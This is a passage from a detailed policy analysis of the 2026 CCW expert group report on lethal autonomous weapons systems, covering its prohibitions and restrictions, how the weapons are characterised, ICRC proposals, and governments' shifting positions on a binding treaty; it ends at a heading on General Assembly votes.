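Another change in the report makes foresight harder. It now describes a LAWS as weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The Chair thought the new words meant the same, but Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and any of several weapons strike it, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. On Sari's reading, it may not be possible to determine in advance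 which combination will count as the weapon system.

This makes testing difficult. A network with ten sensors, five analysis programs and eight types of weapon can combine one of each in 400 ways. A thousand tests spread evenly would cover each combination only two or three times, and testers could infer very little about any one combination from a failure rate of one in a thousand for the whole network.

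### Explanations and verdicts

Neither the United States nor Russia has publicly explained the removal of the four terms. Their statements at the preparatory meeting, recorded in the UN transcript, come closest to an explanation. The American delegation said the Group "simply needs more time" on some issues, including how existing IHL rules apply to these weapons and the review of modified systems. Russia repeated that international law fully applies to weapons that use AI. It said that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that LAWS could reduce the harm done in war.

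The American wish to separate legal principles from everything else probably explains more. IHL has no rules called predictability or reliability, so a delegation determined to keep other requirements from looking like law would want to reword or remove the terms. The *Post* pointed out that the Pentagon's own 2023 directive contains provisions similar to the deleted ones. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the directive already requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, and the United States can revise it on its own, whereas other governments could quote an agreed UN text against the United States.

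The Chair called the outcome "a monumental result". He said each delegation had felt it was making difficult concessions, and that this was not a loss. Austria said the level of ambition was "quite below our expectations" and that important paragraphs were gone, though its delegate also called the agreement on core elements no minor feat. Human Rights Watch concluded that the report did not fully reflect the Group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

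Panama regretted the gaps and added a legal reservation. Its delegate said that because the elements are not binding, nobody may interpret them in a way that is incompatible with existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. On that view, the deletions did not make a weapon with unforeseeable effects any more lawful. France listed the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations among the subjects that experts still had to work through.

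## From a ban to prohibitions and restrictions

The campaign against autonomous weapons began in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called on states to ban the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons", meaning robots that could choose targets and use force without a human decision. The two groups wanted the ban in place before any army had such robots, as the CCW had done with blinding lasers.

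Pakistan was the first government to back a ban on autonomous weapons, in May 2013. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and the Holy See joined it a year later at the first CCW Meeting of Experts. By August 2020 Human Rights Watch counted thirty states in favour of a ban. Half were in Latin America, and Austria was the only member of the European Union among them. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council on the list, and it wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, which would still have allowed states to build and store them.

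Supporters of a total ban also had to decide which weapons it covered. A ban on every weapon that picks its own targets would have made some thirty countries give up the guns that protect their ships and bases. If the ban exempted those guns, governments could sign it without changing anything.

### One ban becomes two tiers

Under the two-tier approach, states ban some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the rest. In May 2021, the ICRC recommended banning unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. For all others, it recommended limits on targets, time and area, along with human supervision. A ship's defensive gun would fall into the second tier, so a navy could keep it under conditions. In exchange, campaigners had to accept that the first tier would contain only weapons that governments could agree to outlaw.

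Governments soon proposed very different combinations of prohibitions and restrictions. In 2022 France, Germany and several other European states proposed to outlaw systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate weapons with less autonomy. The proposed ban would have required its sponsors to give up little, since few commanders want a weapon they do not control.

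In 2023 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea submitted draft articles on prohibitions and other regulatory measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law". They proposed to forbid autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians and those designed so that the incidental harm would always be excessive, both of which were already unlawful. A second tier of measures included limits on the types of targets and on the duration and area of an operation.

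The expert group's report that year also paired a prohibition with restrictions. The Group concluded, according to Robotic Warfare Blog (2023), that states must not use systems that cannot comply with IHL. It also added limits on targets, duration, area and scale, which the Chair's later drafts developed. Governments could not easily object to the prohibition, because it covered only weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

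The rolling text kept the two-part structure from the start. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 listed four prohibitions, then conditions for using any LAWS not prohibited. A month earlier, in Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), 42 parties had praised the rolling text for following the "widely supported" two-tier approach. Thirteen of the 42, including Pakistan, Austria, Brazil and Mexico, were on the 2020 list of states that wanted a ban. These thirteen had accepted a text that would leave many autonomous weapons lawful, though they may still have wanted a ban.

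### Restating the law or adding to it

Support for "prohibitions and restrictions" can mean support for new rules or only for restating existing ones. The ICRC told the Group in August 2026 that specific prohibitions going beyond existing international humanitarian law were indispensable. Russia saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions, but it could still join the consensus on a report that contains prohibitions because a prohibition may simply repeat existing law.

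One way to tell the two kinds apart is by whether a provision would forbid any weapon or attack that is lawful today. A ban on aiming LAWS at civilians would not, because aiming any weapon at civilians is already illegal, but a ban on aiming them at soldiers would, because soldiers are lawful targets unless they are wounded, have surrendered or are otherwise out of the fight.

The paragraph on manufacture, which the Chair deleted on 3 September, came closer than any other prohibition in the drafts to passing this test. In the December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. They could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, and had to destroy these when they no longer needed them. IHL mostly governs the use of weapons, while specific treaties generally govern possession.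 Even the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers bans their use and transfer but not their production.

According to the UN's transcript, Ukraine's delegate asked on 2 September whether the paragraph was equivalent to the "never under any circumstances" obligations in treaties on weapons of mass destruction. If it was, he said, the Group should use the same words. If it was not, the Group was about to create another standard whose scope and limits needed further thought. Australia could accept the paragraph on the basis that a future instrument would set out the exceptions.

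When the Chair removed the paragraph the next day, Cuba objected that most delegations in the room had supported it, and New Zealand thought the Group could still have kept its substance in less prescriptive language. The UN's transcript shows that Chile and the Philippines also regretted the loss. The report therefore contains no statement that governments may not stockpile weapons they could never lawfully use.

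The following table sorts the main provisions of the September 2026 report, as the Chair and delegations described them around the time of adoption.

| Provision | Restates IHL or adds to it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully | Restates | The same rule covers every weapon |
| No attacks on civilians or civilian objects with LAWS | Restates | This is the rule of distinction |
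| Use of LAWS only under the law of armed conflict | Restates | That law already governs all weapons |
| Responsibility stays with people, and states act against violations | Restates | Ukraine called the duty to suppress violations customary law |
| Legal review of new LAWS | Depends on the state | Parties to Additional Protocol I already have this duty; Türkiye accepted it only within its own obligations |
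| Control and human judgement | Disputed | Türkiye denies that it is a new standard; Austria and others wanted one |
| Operational measures for exercising control | Adds, as guidance | IHL sets no general limits on how long or how widely a weapon may search |
| Steps to reduce risk, such as training and measures against bias | Adds, as guidance | IHL has no separate rule on bias, though Ukraine derives one from the duty of precautions |

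All the outright prohibitions restate existing law. The provisions that may add to it are in the second tier, where governments wrote them as measures rather than bans. The ICRC had asked for a new ban in the first tier and a new restriction in the second.

Restating that existing law covers a new weapon can change what armies do, even if it creates no new rule. On 2 September Ukraine asked the Group to replace "should" with "must" in the paragraphs on bias, because it regards reducing bias as part of the precautions that an attacker owes civilians. If other governments agreed, a commander could no longer treat biased software as a purely technical fault. But this depends on governments accepting how the law applies, and Türkiye's conditions show that a state can accept the wording while reserving its position on what it requires.

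Restating law also carries the risk that a list of familiar duties looks complete, so that a government could later argue that anything missing from it is allowed. In its first reaction to the draft of 3 September, recorded in the UN's transcript, Switzerland checked first whether the text preserved existing obligations without weakening or qualifying them, and then whether it kept the "essential logic" of two tiers. On a preliminary reading, Switzerland thought the draft did both.

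### Weapons aimed at people

In an August 2026 paper, the ICRC asked for two provisions that the July draft lacked. The first would have banned the development and use of LAWS designed or used to be set off by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words come from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC's proposal would thus treat a drone that targets soldiers much like an anti-personnel mine.

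The drafts of November 2024, December 2025 and July 2026 contained no such ban. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* named anti-personnel systems as one of two major gaps, citing the risk that biased design would discriminate against particular people or groups.

The ICRC's main reason concerns people who have stopped fighting. A soldier can become a protected person in a second, by dropping a rifle to surrender or collapsing from a wound, and the weapon would have to detect this. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violations against civilians, the wounded or those surrendering. It also mentioned the prohibition of "no quarter", which forbids a force from refusing to spare survivors.

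The ICRC's other reasons concern what would happen once the weapons existed. Police and security forces might acquire them, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which has to be judged for each person. A rule that applied only to use in war would not cover a sentry gun outside a prison, for example. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire the weapons. These risks are reasons to prohibit development as well as use, so the ICRC's ban covers both.

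Governments that oppose the ban can point out that IHL allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers at almost any time, and does not generally distinguish between targets recognised by a person and those recognised by a sensor. The ban would also have the odd result that an autonomous munition could destroy a tank and kill its crew of four, but could not fire at one soldier beside it. The United States instead deals with the risk through a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons that select people.

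The danger to civilians is also low in some places. A garrison that expects a night assault across a fenced and evacuated strip might be safer with a gun that reacts faster than a sentry, and South Korean companies have built sentry guns for the border with North Korea. The ICRC said lawful uses were difficult to envisage, which does not rule them out. An opponent of a ban could reasonably ask why states should ban a weapon everywhere because it is dangerous in most places.

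The strip is a weak example because attackers may try to surrender there too, and a soldier who is hit and tries to crawl away remains in the gun's field of fire. The same objection applies less strongly to the tank crew, since the munition's profile describes the tank and a crew that abandons it has some chance of escaping the strike. The argument for the ban therefore depends on whether the machine can recognise surrender and injury. Better sensors would weaken the argument, unless one shares the separate ethical view that software should never select people as targets.

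### Tanks, buses and car bombs

The ICRC's second proposal was to restrict LAWS to targets that are military objectives by nature. Under Additional Protocol I, an object can become a military objective in four ways: by its nature, like a warship; by its location, like a bridge an army needs; by its purpose, like a hotel an army has decided to turn into a barracks; or by its current use, like a school serving as a headquarters. Only the first depends on what the object is, and the others depend on facts that can change while a weapon is in the air.

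The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time. The bus is protected again once it returns to civilian work, but its shape, colour and engine heat stay the same. A munition that learned to recognise the bus while it carried soldiers therefore cannot detect that its status has changed.

The limit had appeared in the Chair's drafts from 2024. Article 36 thought it was meant to address the problems anti-personnel systems pose for distinction, because a rule restricting the weapons to military *objects* would, read literally, keep them from targeting people. The December 2025 draft referred only to "military objects", which is not the usual legal term, but the ICRC cited that version as an example of its restriction. The limit was gone by July 2026, so campaigners also lost the closest thing to an anti-personnel rule in the drafts.

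Opponents have a better argument here than on weapons aimed at people. In current wars, attackers drive lorries packed with explosives into the gates of military bases. Such a lorry is a civilian object by nature but a military objective by use, so under the ICRC's rule a defensive gun could not engage it on its own, even if there were only seconds to respond. The same may be true of a commercial quadcopter carrying a grenade. An army using automatic defences against such drones would have to argue that the grenade changed the drone's nature, which its enemies' lawyers would dispute.

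A narrower rule might meet this objection. States could exempt close defence of an occupied position, where an incoming object's behaviour shows its purpose, and keep the limit for weapons that search for targets. Under the Pentagon directive, whether a weapon needs senior approval already depends partly on whether it is defensive. The narrower rule would still protect the bus from a munition searching a road, and would let guards keep automatic protection against the lorry. The ICRC's proposed sentence contained no such exception.

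### Which weapons the text describes

These rules all apply to LAWS, so their scope depends on which weapons count as LAWS. The Group uses the term "characterisation" to avoid suggesting that it has agreed on a legal definition. In July 2024 the Chair proposed a short characterisation, quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), which covers any weapon that "can select and engage a target" on its own once someone has activated it. Article 36 welcomed it as close to the ICRC's description.

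The verbs in the draft changed first. By November 2024 it covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, and by December 2025 they had to "identify, select, and engage" it. If an analyst marks twelve vehicles on a screen as enemy vehicles and a munition decides which of them to strike and when, the munition selects and engages its targets, so the earlier wording covers it. Under the December 2025 wording, a government could say that the analyst had identified the targets and that the munition was therefore not a LAWS.

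The longer list has some merit, because without "identify" the characterisation might cover fairly ordinary guided missiles that choose among targets a person has already recognised. But a munition that arrives over twelve marked vehicles usually has to find them again with its own sensor, which is hard to distinguish from identification. The Chair was still adjusting the characterisation in September 2025, when he put forward a revised version during the session (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

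The word "lethal" caused a different problem. It had been in the Group's title since the start, but IHL also protects people from injury and their homes from destruction, and the CCW's own protocol on lasers deals with weapons that blind. If LAWS were only weapons that kill, a government might argue that a munition used against empty buildings was not one. Under a separate line in the December draft, a system remained a LAWS even when someone used it to injure people or damage objects.

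A later draft by the Chair, quoted in Sari (2026), still did not mention death in its main sentence. The final version does, covering systems able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" (paragraph 25 of the report, reproduced by EJIL: Talk!). At first glance, this looks like a victory for those who wanted a narrow text.

On 4 September, before the Group adopted the report, the Chair put a different reading on record in a formal meeting. He said the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the manner of engagement, so the test is what a system can do, not its designer's purpose or its primary function. He added that the Group had considered proposals to use those criteria and had not adopted them, according to the UN's transcript. On this reading, a munition that can kill a radar crew is a LAWS even when its commander sends it against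 an unattended antenna, while an automatic system that can only jam a drone's signal is probably not.

The Chair also addressed targets that a person has specified. The characterisation still covers a system that picks its own targets within a category. A "specific group of targets", by contrast, is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction.

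The two parts of his reading are hard to reconcile. If capability alone decides whether a munition is a LAWS, its classification never changes. But if choosing a specific formation takes an attack outside the characterisation, the same munition could be a LAWS when it searches a valley for tanks and an ordinary guided weapon when an officer sends it against six tanks she has already found. That result may be sensible, because the officer has made the choice that critics worry about leaving to a machine, but it means a government may classify a weapon partly by how it says it will use it.

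The Chair invited comments, and only Türkiye took the floor. Its delegate put Türkiye's own understanding of the paragraph on record but did not dispute the Chair's reading. That reading is therefore good evidence of how the Group proceeded. But silence is weaker evidence than agreed words in the report, and a government that later dislikes the reading can argue that the text leaves the point open.

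Defining a weapon system by capability also covers more than some governments may have intended. Sari points out that a weather station may supply a missile battery with useful data even though the battery can fire without it. The old requirement of functional integration excluded the station. Without that requirement, equipment that only might feed into an autonomous attack could count as part of a weapon system, and parties to Additional Protocol I might have to review it as one. In 2024 the advocacy group Article 36 had the opposite concern, that "integrated combination" would suggest a single physical unit and leave out systems spread over several machines.

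### When the description empties the rule

A strict promise not to build autonomous weapons can rule out little if the weapons are defined narrowly, as they were in Britain. Its military doctrine of 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent and direction. British ministers could then say that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to build any, since no machine of the time came close to meeting that definition. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence criticised the definition for being out of step with those of other governments.

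The same thing can happen to a treaty. States could adopt the ICRC's ban on LAWS that target people, with its wording intact, and then argue only about what LAWS means. They might disagree about three weapons, each with a working stop command: a sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters a border strip, a drone that its maker sells for hunting vehicles but whose software can also find and attack people, and a drone that an officer sends after the members of one enemy squad, whose position she has found.

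| What counts as a LAWS | Sentry gun | Vehicle-hunting drone | Drone sent after one squad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only weapons that nobody can stop after launch | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Only weapons designed mainly to kill people | Banned | Not banned | Banned |
| No weapon whose targets a person has specified in any way | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| The September 2026 wording, on the Chair's reading | Banned | Banned when used against people | Probably not banned |

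The first description, which is one condition in China's definition of LAWS, would limit the ban to weapons that cannot be switched off. A manufacturer could avoid the second by changing how it markets the weapon. The third would exclude every weapon, because someone always specifies some target, even if only "any person in this strip".

The report's description is the strongest of the four, and it still probably leaves the squad outside the ban, because an officer made the decision to attack it. But her drone would be no better than the sentry gun at noticing that a squad member had dropped his rifle, and the ICRC wanted the ban mainly because of this weakness.

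The report's weakness is its prohibitions, which, as far as the record shows, forbid nothing new. Governments therefore gave up little by accepting the broad characterisation alongside them. They also kept the option of revising that characterisation. The December draft allowed for modifying it later and for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Türkiye relied on a similar clause in the final text when it called paragraph 25 descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. If negotiators ever attach a ban on targeting people to that paragraph, governments that want to keep such weapons could try to renegotiate the description instead of opposing the ban.

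## How governments moved on the question of a treaty

States have disagreed since 2014 about whether autonomous weapons require new binding rules. Support for such rules has grown a great deal, but much less among the governments with the most advanced weapons. A few of those governments moved closer to supporting a treaty, though none demanded one unconditionally. A government can accept every prohibition in the September 2026 report and still oppose a treaty, because the prohibitions restate existing law and the report is not binding.

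### Four periods

From 2014 to 2016 the argument was mainly about a ban. Five states had called for one by the end of the first Meeting of Experts, and nineteen by the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, twelve of them in Latin America. Most other delegations were still trying to define the weapons.

Between 2017 and 2019 the dispute shifted to whether negotiations should start. In November 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty. Eighty-two countries attended the April 2018 session, and Stop Killer Robots reported that the vast majority of participating states wanted the CCW to agree that November to begin negotiating a binding instrument. Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed this to the Group in August. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), a small number of military powers, most notably Russia and the United States, blocked progress.

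In 2021 the Group failed to agree on any recommendation about its future. UNA-UK blamed Britain, the United States, India and Russia for using the consensus rule to block one. Two years later governments agreed on a mandate to write elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

This arrangement let governments support negotiations in 2025 and 2026 without saying what kind of final text they wanted. The table gives the clearest dated evidence for thirteen governments. The votes it lists are on the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons.

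| Government | 2014–2019 | 2021–2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Proposed treaty negotiations (joint paper, August 2018) | Led the first resolution (November 2023) | Wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol (statement, September 2026) |
| Brazil | Proposed treaty negotiations (joint paper, August 2018) | Listed elements "conducive to a legally binding instrument" (joint paper, June 2021) | Wanted negotiations, preferably on a binding protocol (statement, September 2026) |
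| Pakistan | Repeated its call for a ban (April 2018 session) | Proposed a legal instrument (working paper, 2023) | Ready to negotiate "an instrument" (joint paper, November 2025) |
| France | Proposed a political declaration (joint paper, November 2017) | Proposed to ban some weapons and regulate others (joint paper, 2022) | Said the next mandate "could be" for negotiations (statement, September 2026) |
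| Germany | Proposed a political declaration (joint paper, November 2017) | Proposed to ban some weapons and regulate others (joint paper, 2022) | Ready to negotiate "an instrument" (joint paper, November 2025) |
| Netherlands | Accepted its advisers' report, which rejected a moratorium (October 2015) | Proposed to ban some weapons and regulate others (joint paper, 2022) | Chaired the Group and did not sign the joint paper (November 2025) |
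| United Kingdom | Saw no need for a prohibition (Foreign Office, April 2015) | Sponsored draft articles based on IHL (joint paper, 2023) | Wanted a new mandate, without mentioning binding rules (statement, September 2026) |
| United States | Stressed the benefits of autonomy (working paper, 2018) | Sponsored draft articles (2023) and voted for the resolution (November 2023) | Favoured voluntary norms (Review Conference, November 2026) |
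| Russia | Doubted that the talks should continue (2014) | Voted against the resolution (November 2023) | Saw no convincing case for new restrictions (statement, September 2026) |
| India | Warned against a "rush to judgement" (2014–2015) | Voted against the resolution (November 2023) | Wanted time to continue deliberations (statement, September 2026) |
| Israel | Called meaningful human control too vague (November 2015) | Abstained (November 2023) | Stressed that the report leaves the nature of any instrument open (statement, September 2026) |
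| Türkiye | – | Abstained (November 2023) | Rejected any step towards a binding instrument (statement, 4 September 2026) |
| China | Called for a ban on use (April 2018) | Defined "unacceptable" systems (working paper, 2022) | Supported new rules that all can accept (statements, September 2026) |

### Governments that moved

At the Group's first meeting in November 2017, France and Germany proposed that the CCW's parties adopt a political declaration affirming that people should make the final decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control over the weapons they use. A code of conduct could follow, and a committee of technical experts could keep governments informed. Neither the declaration nor the code would be legally binding, though a state that broke the declaration would lose some credibility.

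Governments could agree on a declaration quickly, but it satisfied neither camp. In *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* (2017), Stop Killer Robots asked for a protocol by the end of 2019 that would ban developing, making and using fully autonomous weapons. Opponents had little reason to accept a declaration to avoid a treaty, because they could already block a treaty by withholding consensus.

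By September 2025 both countries had joined the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the Chair's rolling text. Brazil read out the statement on the last day of that month's session, and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) called it one of the meeting's highlights. In the version that the United Nations (2025) issued as a working paper, the sponsors called the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" but did not say that the instrument should be binding.

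France remained cautious a year later. According to the UN's transcript of the preparatory meeting, the French delegate said the next mandate could be one to negotiate, then acknowledged that other governments might disagree and offered to work on a mandate everyone could accept. Germany asked for deeper work on "a meaningful instrument" and did not mention negotiations in either of its own statements. Both governments had thus moved from a declaration instead of negotiations to negotiations with an open result.

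The draft text had also moved closer to the position of France and Germany. In 2017, the main alternative to the declaration they proposed was a total ban, which the two-tier draft had since replaced. Pakistan, which had first called for a total ban, signed the same statement as France, so its position had probably changed more than France's.

The Netherlands changed its position in response to its own advisers. Their 2015 report rejected a moratorium on developing the weapons as impractical. After their 2021 report favoured a ban on fully autonomous systems, the government joined France and Germany's two-tier proposal of 2022. Its absence from the 42 is weak evidence of its views, since a Dutch ambassador was chairing the Group and had to deal with both sides.

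Britain went from seeing no need for new rules to helping write them, but continued to prefer that they not be binding. In April 2015 the Foreign Office saw no need for a prohibition because, it said, IHL already regulated the area sufficiently. By 2022 Britain was co-sponsoring a set of principles, and in 2023 it co-sponsored the draft articles based on IHL. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026 its delegate welcomed the Group's report and asked for a new mandate that would keep the consensus, but did not commit Britain to a binding text.

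The United States has opposed a binding treaty under every administration since the talks began, but its willingness to support measures short of one has varied. In December 2021, under President Biden, the American delegation proposed a non-binding code of conduct. In 2023 the United States sponsored the draft articles, launched its political declaration on military AI and voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. It voted for the second a year later.

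The United States, under President Trump, voted against the third resolution on LAWS in November 2025. That autumn it also opposed a broader resolution on military AI. The United Nations recorded the Assembly's final vote on that resolution as 167 to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also against. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) describes the resolution as addressing the larger picture of AI in weapons, so the American objection evidently went beyond a treaty on LAWS.

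The Trump administration stayed in the Geneva talks. In September 2026 its delegate asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical issues. The delegate also proposed that governments voluntarily tell one another how they apply international humanitarian law to these weapons. These requests would make sense if the administration expected to shape a text that would not be binding.

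Some governments moved in smaller ways. New Zealand endorsed a treaty in late 2021, and by November 2026 it was one of seven states that, according to JURIST, led the demand for a binding protocol. Argentina became less definite in its support. It had sponsored the draft protocol of 2022, and Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report* (2024) listed it as supporting a binding instrument. A year later it was not among the 42. At the preparatory meeting it asked for a mandate aimed at "adopting an instrument" with clear rules, but left out the word "binding".

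### Governments that kept their position

Brazil called for a ban in November 2017 and Austria in April 2018. Both still seek a treaty, although they now accept one that bans only some of the weapons. The title of Brazil's June 2021 paper with Chile and Mexico referred to a framework "Conducive to a Legally Binding Instrument" (cited in *Areas of Alignment*, 2021, by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, Harvard's human rights clinic). In September 2026 Brazil told the preparatory meeting that merely continuing the deliberations was not an acceptable outcome. Austria said that another mandate to deliberate would solve none of the issues left open in the Group's last week.

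Pakistan has long wanted a treaty. Its 2023 paper proposed an international legal instrument on LAWS, and it was among the five most active countries in the March 2026 session. Its neighbour India has opposed a treaty throughout. Pakistan therefore has more to gain from a rule that would also bind India than from one that only willing states join, which may be one reason it has kept pressing its case within the CCW.

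Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye have all resisted a treaty, but on different terms. Russia wants the Group to "remain a forum for discussions". According to the UN's transcript, it complained at the opening of the preparatory meeting that some governments and campaigners used humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to demand prohibitions on particular weapons. Türkiye is the most categorical. It opposes any step towards a binding instrument, and on 4 September 2026 it said, according to the UN's transcript, that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and industrial activity or require anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye exports armed drones, so its interest in that reservation is commercial as well as military.

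India did not rule out an instrument, but wanted one that took every state's security concerns into account. It welcomed the elements as a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked for more time to deliberate. It also wanted governments to use the Group to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Israel said only that the report did not prejudge the nature of any outcome and that people should read it that way. Türkiye rejected a treaty in one sentence. India and Israel did not reject one outright, and their positions could reasonably be seen as slightly more open, or merely as more polite.

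### China

China has supported new rules for longer than any other permanent member of the Security Council, but its support has always depended on a narrow definition of autonomous weapons. In a paper for the Review Conference of December 2016, it favoured a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers. In April 2018 it told the expert group that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Human Rights Watch found it unsurprising that China, one of the countries most advanced in pursuing such weapons, limited the proposed ban to their use.

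In a working paper that month, China listed five features of the weapons it meant. They are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, have indiscriminate effects, and can learn from their environment and extend their functions beyond what people expect.

In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with these features "unacceptable" and proposed that states prohibit them. It called a second class of systems "acceptable". These may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, which includes a person being able to suspend them at any time.

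The prohibited class is so narrow that it excludes the radar-hunting munition from the earlier example. Nobody can contact that munition after launch, so nobody can stop it. But it does not learn, and it strikes only one type of radar, so it does not have all five features. It is not clearly "acceptable" either, because a person cannot suspend it. The 2022 definitions thus leave an ordinary weapon, of a kind that armies already own, in neither class. A developer could keep a more dangerous weapon out of the prohibited class just by adding a stop command.

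The indiscriminate-effects condition narrows the ban further. International humanitarian law already forbids the use of indiscriminate weapons, so China's proposal would ban the use of only a small subset of them.

At the preparatory meeting of September 2026, the Chinese delegation supported "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies" and the continued development of rules within the CCW. It wanted the Review Conference to reach a mandate acceptable to all. It did not repeat its call for a ban or say whether the rules should be binding. The remarks were brief and passed through an interpreter and speech-recognition software, so their exact wording is weak evidence, but both of the delegation's statements leave out these points.

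China may have wanted credit for supporting a ban that would not restrict its own programmes, or it may sincerely favour a narrow protocol and see no point in campaigning for one while the United States and Russia are opposed. The five features fit either explanation, but it seems clear that counting China as a supporter of the treaty that Austria and Brazil want would be a mistake.

### Whether existing law is enough

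All the governments in the talks agree that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. As Human Rights Watch (2021) observed before the Sixth Review Conference, they disagree about whether that law is adequate. Russia made the fullest case against a treaty. At the preparatory meeting of September 2026, it argued that existing law is adequate, that autonomy has benefits, and that each state should be free to choose its own forms of control.

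The case for relying on existing law is that IHL regulates conduct and effects whatever the technology. A commander who attacks civilians breaks the same rule whether the weapon is an autonomous drone or a rifle. If armies ignore that rule, the remedy is to enforce it, since people who break existing law would presumably break a new treaty too. Russia accordingly said that the solution lies purely in full compliance with IHL, the CCW and its protocols.

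Enforcing existing law works well against deliberate violations, but it does not help when two armies both mean to obey the law and read it differently. Suppose two allies have the same radar-seeking munition and the same photograph of a village. Lawyers for one army think the commander must be able to foresee who will be near the radar throughout the 40-minute search. Lawyers for the other require only a reasonable effort with the information available at launch. One army refuses the mission and the other carries it out. Both believe they have complied, so there is no agreed violation to enforce the law against. Austria had this problem in mind when it asked for legal clarity instead of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

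A treaty would help these two armies only if it settled what the commander must foresee. A treaty based on the September 2026 elements would not do so, because governments removed the provisions on predictability and on effects that nobody can anticipate. The supporters' argument therefore calls for a more detailed text, and making the present text binding would only partly address it.

Supporters of a treaty can also point to the CCW itself, whose parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 even though IHL already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. That protocol would have been superfluous if general rules were always enough, yet both Russia and the United States have joined it. Opponents might reply that a blinding laser is one kind of device with one forbidden effect, whereas engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. That is a good reason to expect a treaty on autonomy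 to be harder to write, but it does not show that IHL is sufficient without one.

A more common objection in 2026 was that binding rules would be premature. Singapore, which also hopes for robust binding rules, argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. India noted how quickly the technology was changing. The United States had asked for more time on a few specific issues.

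Norway answered that governments can settle open issues during negotiations, and that the mandates to negotiate on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s had provided for expert meetings alongside. The ICRC's delegate said that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and that the remaining issues were no reason for delay. Ireland said that armies were increasingly using such systems on the battlefield. The weakness of the objection that open issues must be settled first is that governments raising it rarely say when, or on what condition, they would negotiate. The American list is an exception, because the Group could finish it and governments could then see whether the United States changed its answer.

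Singapore's point about participation is stronger, since it would still hold in ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) replied that a treaty can influence states that never join it, by setting norms and stigmatising a technology. The record of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty supports both sides. Most countries gave up anti-personnel mines, including a few that never joined. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave. India told the preparatory meeting that governments should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies, which suggests it thought a treaty could affect countries outside it.

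The claim that autonomy may spare civilians has the same limits as the American examples of 2018, which concerned precision more than the choice of targets. Even if autonomy makes each attack less likely to harm civilians, the total harm may rise if there are more attacks. If an army makes 100 strikes and 10 percent of them harm civilians, a new weapon that cuts the rate to 4 percent reduces the number of harmful strikes only if the army makes fewer than 250 strikes with it. At 400 strikes, 16 would harm civilians. Cheap weapons that need few operators make it easier to carry out that many. In the Assembly's 2025 resolution, governments expressed a related concern that autonomous weapons might lower the threshold for conflict.

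The argument is also much stronger against a total ban than against restrictions. An army could keep a munition that is better at avoiding civilians and accept limits on where it searches and for how long. Opponents of restrictions would have to show that particular limits would lead to more civilian deaths, as limits on a ship's defensive gun might.

Finally, Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Armies differ in weapons and training, so a single procedure could suit some of them badly. Yet the CCW's parties have accepted common technical standards before, including the failure rates for scattered mines in amended Protocol II. India praised that protocol in September 2026 for balancing humanitarian concerns with legitimate defence needs, and said it had made all its anti-personnel mines detectable. So at least one opponent accepts a common standard when it is easy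 to measure. As the opponents point out, nobody has yet proposed an equally measurable standard for human control.

### Votes in the General Assembly

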